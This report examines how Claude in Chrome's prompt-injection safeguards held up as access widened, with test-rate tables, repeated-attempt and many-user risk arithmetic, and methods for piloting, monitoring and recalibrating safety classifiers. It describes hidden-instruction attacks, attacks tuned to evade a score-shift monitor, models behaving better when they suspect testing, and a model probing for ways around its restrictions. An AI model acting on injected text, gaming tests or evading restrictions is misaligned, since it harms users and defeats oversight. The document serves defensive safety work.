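Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list the steps in 2025. The general release followed in 2026.

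| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, a premium plan | |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue while the user does something else |
| 29 September | Everyone on the Max waiting list | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the default model; work across several tabs |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Claude Opus 4.5 as an option; scheduled tasks; users can approve a whole plan at once |
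| 18 December | All paid plans, in beta | Link to Anthropic's coding tool; controls for company administrators |
| 2026 | General release on all paid plans | Claude can approve its own actions after an automated check |

Almost every step expanded what Claude could do as well as adding users. A scheduled task may run when nobody is watching, and an agent with several tabs open can carry information from one site to another. The pilot's results therefore applied to a simpler product than most people eventually received.

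### Better safeguards on the same test

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison that separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the models. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated web environment, and Anthropic measured the success rate of the attacks that the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Safeguards from November |
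|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For Sonnet 4, the new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards would have reduced it only to 7.6%. On this test, improving the safeguards helped more than switching to the better model.

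In the pilot's test in August, the safeguards stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in November the same safeguards stopped only 22% of such attacks for Sonnet 4 and 5% for Opus 4.5. The tests differ too much to say exactly why the share fell. One plausible reason is that Anthropic had built the safeguards with the August attacks in mind, which would have made the pilot figure too favourable.

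The attack success rate also depends on the model used. Anthropic drew attention to Opus 4.5, but in October it had made Haiku 4.5, a faster and cheaper model, the extension's default. With the new safeguards, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time on Haiku and 1.4% on Opus. The gap has since narrowed on some tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than two of them on another benchmark.

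### The same model on a harder test

Later models resisted almost every attack in the November test, so Anthropic replaced that test. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, looked for new attacks in more complex web environments. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in the new test succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025.

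The earlier rate for Opus 4.5 with its new safeguards was 1.4%, so the new rate was about 12 times higher against better attackers. The safeguards had stopped more than 80% of otherwise successful attacks on the old test but stopped only about 5% on the new one. The stronger attacks are the most likely explanation, though some settings also differed between the tests, including how much the model reasoned before acting. Anthropic also changed how it judged success, but the November method sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so correcting that should have lowered the rate.

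Anthropic had therefore opened the extension to all paid plans with safeguards that would have done little against these attacks. It hadn't claimed otherwise, and had warned in November that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk". But a reader who saw only the fall from 11.2% to 1.4% would have thought the product much safer against a skilled attacker than it was.

Anthropic responded by training its models on more attacks and extending its probes to recognise more kinds of attack. The probes scan a page's content for hidden instructions and warn Claude if they find any. Anthropic also added a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. It calls the combination of probes and action checks "auto mode".

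A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic says the probes and the action checks fail independently because the probes examine what Claude reads and the action checks examine what it does. That is a good reason to expect some independence, but an attack that asks for something close to the user's own request might still get past both.

### What the zero covers

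The new test has 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that model's results with an earlier set of safeguards. The card for Opus 5 gives the results with auto mode.

| Model, with reasoning turned on | Successful attempts without safeguards | With the earlier safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
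| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | | 0% |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks, but Mythos 5 was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Its zero therefore depends much more on auto mode. A developer who saw only the last column couldn't tell that a fault in auto mode would expose Mythos 5 far more than Sonnet 5.

The drop from 0.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that auto mode works better than the earlier safeguards, because successful attempts fell only from about six in 1,290 to one. With reasoning turned off, the number rose from zero to one. Anthropic's help page for users, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives a rate of "less than 0.08%", which is probably also based on the single success.

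The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 environments. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all such environments, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. A more serious limitation is that the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. The result therefore shows only that newer defences stop attacks designed for an older model. Opus 4.5 also did well on a test until people wrote better attacks.

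The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The figures don't show whether it can be. Even on this test, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with auto mode, although Anthropic says the successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios.

Newer models have made the tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that the latest Fable and Mythos models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they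 were being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in use.

### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, as a heavy user's chance of a false flag grows with use. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 200. These figures overstate the risk when some targets are much easier than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, which can be compared with what independence would predict.

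| Attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

More than a third of the attacks still failed after 100 attempts, so repetition didn't help every attack equally. But an attacker was 13 times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts as with one.

A safeguard can also look more useful against one attempt than against many. In a coding test of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that safeguards cut an attacker's success rate per attempt by 70%, from 7.0% to 2.1%. But when the attacker had 200 attempts, the safeguards cut the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded by only about a third, from 57.5% to 37.5%. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the safeguards made no significant difference to an attacker with 200 attempts.

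Anthropic points out that these tests favour the attacker. Real attackers don't usually know the exact task an agent will be doing, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone will notice. Wide access partly removes these protections, because anyone with a paid account can now rehearse attacks on their own copy of the extension. During the pilot, they would have had to be among the first 1,000 users.

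### One web page and many users

An attacker can also target many people with one attempt by putting the text on a public page. Suppose that one user in 100 encounters an attack each month. With 1,000 users, there would be ten encounters, and about one would succeed at the pilot's rate of 11.2%. With a million users, there would be 10,000 encounters, of which 100 would succeed at a rate of 1% and eight at 0.08%. At 0.08%, the success rate would be 140 times lower than in the pilot, but more people would be harmed each month.

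These figures are averages, and a low average could consist of many harmless months and one very bad one. If everyone runs the same model and safeguards, an attack that works against one person's agent may work against the agents of most people who open the same page.

The pilot was also too small to reveal much about real attacks if they were rare. If one user in 10,000 encountered an attack each month, a group of 1,000 would have had about a 10% chance of encountering one in a given month. Anthropic says it uses real-world monitoring to collect new attacks, but it doesn't say in its announcements how many users have encountered one or how many attacks succeeded. All the published rates come from tests, so they can't show whether the safeguards performed better or worse in actual use after each expansion.

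### Which of the pilot's protections lasted

Widening the pilot first removed the protection of a small test group. Anthropic still advises people to avoid sensitive sites and to use a separate browser profile without access to bank or health accounts. A thousand selected testers might follow that advice, but the general public is less likely to, particularly since much of the extension's appeal is that it works with accounts people already use.

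Anthropic has kept the block on adult and pirated-content sites, but Claude can now open financial sites if the user gives permission. Blocklists are also hard to complete, and Anthropic says its own probably misses some sites. Companies can use an allowlist, which limits Claude to sites an administrator has approved. It excludes unknown sites by default, so it remains useful even as attackers create new ones. Most individual users have no administrator to maintain an allowlist.

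Confirmations have changed most. One version of the extension's side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and its default is now "Automatically approve". Claude still asks before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and users can choose to approve each action themselves.

Asking users for approval less often may not make them less safe. Someone who has to approve every click will probably stop reading the requests, as hospital staff did with frequent alerts, while an automated check doesn't get worse with repetition. But the check can make the same mistake for every user at once. The general-release announcement gives no figure for how often the check blocks harmless actions, so it is hard to judge whether users will leave it on.

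A successful attack can now do more harm, too. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says the user's skills and connectors, which link Claude to other services, now also work in the browser. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may be able to reach more of the user's information than it could during the pilot. The injection tests expose a working product to hostile text, so they wouldn't find an ordinary software flaw in the extension, such as one that let a website send it commands directly.

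## How developers can estimate the loss before extending a safeguard

Several of the browser pilot's protections weakened or disappeared as Anthropic gave more people access. Before extending a safeguard, a developer can look for such changes and measure many of them. The steps below are in order, from comparing the products on paper to monitoring the safeguard after launch.

### List what the pilot relied on

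A pilot result applies to the conditions of the pilot, so the developer should write those down and compare them with the conditions in each product that will get the safeguard. For example, a company that piloted a misuse monitor in its chat app and wants to extend it to a coding tool and an API should compare the chat app's conditions with those of the other two products.

| Condition | Pilot in the chat app | Coding tool | API |
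|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Short messages | Whole code repositories | Whatever customers' software sends |
| Model | One version | A version that changes every month | Several versions at once |
| Users | Paying volunteers | Programmers, including security engineers | Customers' own users, whom the company can't identify |
| Experts at hand | The engineers who built the monitor | A product team | The customer's staff, if it has any |
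| Compute | No fixed limit | A fixed share of the product's budget | A fixed share of the product's budget |
| Response time | Someone reads each alert within an hour | An agent can do damage within minutes | Staff may not be able to read the conversation |

Each difference is a reason to test again. The last cell describes a real problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that some of OpenAI's API customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, so OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's existing safeguards judge those requests one at a time. A monitor that looks for patterns across a user's conversations would have no stored conversations to search. In August OpenAI previewed a system that analyses related requests while the content stays on the customer's servers, and sends OpenAI only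 a limited signal about the type of risk. Customers then investigate alerts using their own records, so how well an alert is investigated depends on the customer.

Products can also differ in what counts as an error. On The Prodcast, Google's podcast about running large software systems, Felipe, a technical lead on the Gemini safety team, gives the example of a hospital that may need detailed answers about medical procedures, which a company making games for children would want blocked. Flagging such an answer would be correct for the games company but a false positive for the hospital.

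The list takes little effort to make, but it includes only the differences people thought of. Felipe says his team cannot predict every way a model will fail and has to keep watching for failures after launch.

### Run the safeguard silently in every product

In a silent trial, a safeguard scores live traffic without blocking anything. Hospitals have tested sepsis models this way, and Anthropic ran its redesigned misuse classifiers silently for a month. The older safeguards should stay on during the trial. The developer also needs to decide beforehand how staff will respond if the trial reveals an urgent threat, because ignoring one to keep the measurement clean would be hard to defend.

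The developer should calculate the errors for each product separately. Suppose one day of a silent trial gives these results:

| Product | Harmless requests | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 8,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.05% |
| Coding tool | 1,900,000 | 19,000 | 1% |
| API | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| All products | 10,000,000 | 28,000 | 0.28% |

The classifier flags one in 20 harmless API requests, but the API has so little traffic that the overall rate is still only 0.28%, which might pass a review.

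To find out which flags are wrong, reviewers can label a random sample of them from each product. Missed cases are harder to count because they are scattered through the traffic that the safeguard did not flag. OpenAI has one answer to this in its monitor for agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the first layer's probes pass on what looks suspicious, and that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the remaining activity to the next layer. (Frontier training runs and internal coding sessions skip the probes and go straight to that layer.)

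If the probes miss 200 harmful sessions, a random 5% sample will contain about ten of them. Suppose the next layer detects eight of those. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 160 missed sessions. This is too low because the next layer also misses some harmful sessions, but it is far better than no estimate. The sample can also miss rare cases. If the probes missed only two sessions, there would be about a 90% chance that the sample contained neither.

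A product that has not launched has no traffic to evaluate, so the developer must use traffic from elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI took about 1.3 million real conversations, had newer models rewrite one response in each, and counted how often the new responses showed misbehaviour. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before they could see any data from real use.

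That study forecast how models would behave, not how often a safeguard would err, and predicting a direction is easier than predicting a rate. Committing to a forecast in advance is still worth copying. A company that did so for every safeguard would learn how much its pilots tend to overestimate how well safeguards work, and could correct its next forecast.

As with Anthropic's silent month, the results can't show how users or attackers would react to being blocked.

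### Forecast the alerts and the reviewers' hours

The silent trial supplies the numbers for a staffing forecast. With *N* cases a day, a base rate *b*, recall *r* and a false positive rate *f*,

$$\text{alerts per day} = N\,[\,b\,r + (1-b)\,f\,]$$

Reviewers would need about 2,330 hours a day to read all 28,000 false flags in the example at 5 minutes each, including 1,580 hours for the coding tool's flags. A company expecting that workload would raise the threshold for the coding tool, have a model sort the flags first, or delay extending the safeguard to that tool.

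Developers also need to forecast computing costs. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A pilot on 1% of traffic would incur about 1% of the cost of monitoring all traffic.

Dividing the hours of work by the hours in a shift gives the minimum number of reviewers. A company that hires only that many will have long delays because alerts arrive irregularly. A reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't use that time to read the alerts that will arrive together at eleven.

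The simplest model of this is a queue with one reviewer, in which alerts arrive at random and some take longer to read than others. If the reviewer can handle *μ* cases an hour on average and *λ* arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to a decision is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

A reviewer who takes 5 minutes per case has a capacity of 12 an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
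|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

Raising the load from 11 cases an hour to 11.9 adds 8% to the work but makes the delay ten times as long. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. Developers would not see this in a pilot with 9 cases an hour.

Averages also hide the slowest cases. In this model, the share of cases that take longer than *t* hours is

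$$e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

With 9 arrivals an hour, cases take 20 minutes on average, but 22% take more than half an hour. To decide 95% of cases within half an hour, the reviewer could take only 6 an hour and would be idle half the time. That idle time looks wasteful in a budget, but a manager who cuts it will make decisions slower.

Larger teams finish cases faster if everyone works from one queue. Ten reviewers who share 110 cases an hour are as busy as one reviewer who gets 11, but the average case, including the wait, takes about 9 minutes instead of an hour because someone is more likely to be free. The advantage disappears for cases that only one person can judge, such as those in Burmese when only one reviewer reads it.

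These formulas assume that alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate. In practice, they often come in bursts, for instance when a method for getting past a classifier spreads online, so actual delays will probably be longer than forecast.

### Pilot with ordinary staff and budgets

List recommends that researchers design a trial around the conditions a programme will face at full scale. He calls this "Option C thinking", a play on A/B testing, which compares two versions of something. He wants researchers to use the first trial to collect the evidence they will need to expand the programme, as well as to test whether it works.

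Developers can estimate the loss by piloting the safeguard with the computing budget the product will really have. The product team, rather than the engineers who built the classifier, would set the threshold and handle complaints. The people reading alerts would be typical of those the company could hire if it needed a hundred more.

Keeping some experts in the pilot for comparison helps the company tell whether a poor result means that the safeguard is bad or that ordinary reviewers need more training. The company can plant known harmful examples among the alerts and assign them all at random to experts and ordinary reviewers. If experts recognise 90% of the planted examples and ordinary reviewers 75%, about 100 examples per group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level.

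Nobody seems to have tested this approach on AI safeguards. It could also overestimate the loss, since new reviewers improve with practice and a short pilot would end before they had improved much. But a developer who learns that a safeguard works only with expert reviewers can still pay for experts or use the safeguard in fewer products.

### Widen in stages, with written conditions for stopping

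A staged rollout limits the number of people a fault can affect before someone notices it. But developers can easily read too much into a stage without incidents.

If a share *p* of sessions goes wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a safeguard has not failed in any test session, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of sessions. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million sessions. After 10,000, it is about 300 per million. To rule out a rate above one per million, a developer needs about three million sessions without a failure.

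These limits assume the developer would have noticed every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles. Sessions from the same person are also unlikely to be independent. A thousand sessions from 50 volunteers may provide little more information than 50 independent sessions, in which case the failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

Frequent errors such as false flags are easier to control, and developers can write a quite precise rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer forecasts a false positive rate of 0.1% from the silent trial, and the first stage covers 10,000 harmless requests. The developer expects ten false flags and agrees to pause at 18. If the forecast is right, the chance of a needless pause is about 1.4%. But if the true rate is 0.2%, the rule will trigger only 70% of the time. With 50,000 requests and a limit of 67 flags, the chance of a needless pause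 is still just over 1%, and the rule would almost certainly trigger if the true rate were double the forecast. The calculation assumes independent errors, so clusters of flags from a few users would cause more needless pauses.

Other conditions might concern how long urgent alerts wait, what share of planted cases reviewers miss, and whether coverage falls in any product. Each condition needs a named person with the authority to stop the rollout. Writing the conditions down beforehand matters because the people who decide later will have customers waiting and, as OpenAI's staff found in June, almost any single warning has an innocent explanation.

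NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions, fixed the weaknesses the model had used, and then resumed use on a limited scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a new model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to use by the public.

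### Watch for changes after launch

Traffic keeps changing after the last stage, and a classifier's loss of accuracy can go unnoticed until someone checks its answers. A change in its scores may give an earlier warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored set from normal traffic.

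For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of recent scores and the share of stored scores that fall at or below it, and takes the largest difference between the two:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{stored}}(x) \right|$$

If 95% of the stored scores are below 0.5 but only 70% of the latest 100 are, *D* is at least 0.25. To decide how large *D* must be to trigger an alarm, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and recorded the highest *D* in each. Leong set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values so that ordinary traffic would seldom reach it.

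The main experiment had 800 runs, which combined four safety classifiers, five kinds of changed input, two window lengths and 20 random starting points. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor correctly detected the change in 694 runs (86.8%). With the 100-score window, the alarm came after about 40 changed inputs on average. The monitor also raised an alarm in the other 106 runs, but it either did so too early or also raised one on a matching stream with no change.

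In these tests, most of the changed prompts were harmful and the stored ones were harmless, so the monitor was detecting a sudden increase in harmful requests rather than a loss of accuracy, as Leong acknowledges. In a further test with one classifier, changed inputs had to make up at least 20% of traffic before this monitor could reliably detect them. In a simulation, other methods detected changed inputs that made up 4% of traffic, after about 900 inputs. Misuse that occurs once in 10,000 conversations is far below either level.

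When harmless prompts came from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A developer would therefore have to set the alarm threshold for each product using that product's own traffic. When Leong used 22 attacks designed to get low scores from one classifier, the monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because an attack that succeeds makes the scores look normal.

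### Adjust the threshold after an alarm

Leong also tested a way of adjusting a classifier after an alarm, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method identifies inputs on which the classifier is too unsure for its answer to count. It uses examples with known labels to set a cut-off for the probability the classifier gives each label, so that the correct label passes in, say, 90% of cases. If both "harmful" and "harmless" pass the cut-off for a new input, or neither does, the input goes to a person or another check.

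Suppose a developer has 100 labelled messages, 80 short and 20 long. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the short ones, 0.4 on 11 of the long ones and 0.2 on the other nine. If the developer keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.4, it keeps the correct label for 91 messages. It keeps both labels when the probability of harm is between 0.4 and 0.6, so only those messages need another check.

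Suppose the safeguard then moves to a product where 80% of messages are long. The method gives each long example four times its former weight and each short one a quarter. The 0.4 cut-off now covers the short messages (a total weight of 20) and 11 long ones (44), or 64% of the new traffic. To reach 90% again, the cut-off has to fall to 0.2. The lower cut-off treats more inputs as uncertain without making the classifier more accurate, so reviewers or a larger model will have to check every input with a probability of harm between 0.2 and 0.8.

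Nobody knows the weights in advance, so Leong estimated them by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old from new so completely that every labelled example got the same minimum weight. The adjustment then did almost nothing, with no error message to reveal the failure. Representing each text with only 32 numbers fixed this for two classifiers on one kind of change. For one of them, Llama Guard 3, the share of cases in which the correct label passed rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not test the fix on the other kinds of change.

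The method requires labelled examples at the start but no new labels after an alarm. Without new labels, however, a developer cannot tell whether the automatic adjustment worked. Leong could tell because the experiment's labels were already known. After an alarm, a developer should have people label a fresh sample from the affected product, and treat the adjustment as a temporary fix until they finish.

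Developers know about some changes in advance, most obviously a new version of the underlying model. They can rerun the stored tests and the silent trial before switching to the new version. The tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a newer model may easily recognise that a test environment is artificial, even if it seemed realistic to an older model.

### What developers now promise

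Industries such as aviation and nuclear power put this kind of evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Extending a safeguard to a new product changes the context, so the old argument may not hold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

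The proposal includes several of the steps above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists live monitoring with high recall, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and an alert system that can pause a run automatically. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge would be held accountable for incidents through their performance reviews. Giving several people a veto is a strong protection against one person's optimism, but it also gives each of them a reason to assume that someone else will object.

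The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still extend a misuse classifier to a new product without testing it there. The safety reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November would address this gap if OpenAI treated a new product as a new stage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has also committed to revising its safety reports when a new integration raises a model's risk.

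On 30 November OpenAI suggested limits for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is still a proposal, and OpenAI has an interest in rules that would also bind its competitors.

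### What a pilot cannot forecast

Attackers choose what to send after seeing what the safeguard does, so the miss rate on last month's attacks may be a poor guide to next month's. Parker, a product manager at Google, calls the result "an arms race, effectively". Red-teamers can narrow the uncertainty by attacking the version that is about to launch, and OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolated environments. Even if the red-teamers or models find no way through, thousands of outsiders might still find one within a year.

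Pilots are too small to measure very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails disastrously in no more than one session in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million sessions without such a failure, which would amount to a launch.

A developer can at least estimate how much harm a failure would do before someone fixes it. Felipe says that blocking the exact wording of an attack is very quick but catches only that wording. A more flexible kind of targeted training takes Google a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy, while another round of training the model takes weeks. If people try a new attack 50 times an hour, they will make about 200 attempts during a four-hour fix and about 25,000 during a three-week one. Shortening the time to a fix may do more good than another month of pilot testing, provided someone notices the attack.

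### Delay, or launch with broad blocking?

When tests show that a safeguard isn't ready, a developer can postpone the extension or launch with the threshold set low enough to block much more than necessary. Both have serious drawbacks. OpenAI said that its stricter security after July had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the difficulty of keeping a model within its authorised task without making it give up too easily.

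A developer can roughly compare launching a new model with a broad classifier against delaying the launch by eight weeks. Suppose the model would have a million users, and the classifier would deprive 40,000 specialists of 90% of the model's value. The delay would lose 8 million user-weeks, while eight weeks of broad blocking would lose the equivalent of 288,000. If a week's use is worth $10, launching with broad blocking saves about $77 million compared with waiting.

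Developers have to weigh the cost of waiting against the chance that someone gets past the safeguard during those weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a $200 billion disaster, waiting would be the better choice if it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than about 1 in 2,600. No pilot can measure a probability that small, so developers have to rely on their judgement of the model's capabilities and on what skilled attackers manage to do to it. A company's own estimate is also hard to trust, because the company benefits from an early launch while outsiders bear most of the damage from a disaster. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

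Broad blocking protects people only if harmful requests score higher than most harmless ones. Google's averaging probes gave attacks hidden in very long prompts almost the same score as harmless text, so lowering the threshold enough to stop the attacks would have blocked nearly everyone. A developer whose product has that problem should wait to launch it. If the classifier catches planted attacks and its main fault is flagging too many harmless requests, it is usually better to launch with broad blocking, publish a date for narrowing it, and offer verification to specialists who can't wait until then. The silent trial will often show that some products are ready to launch this way and others aren't, and a company can delay its coding tool without delaying its chat app.
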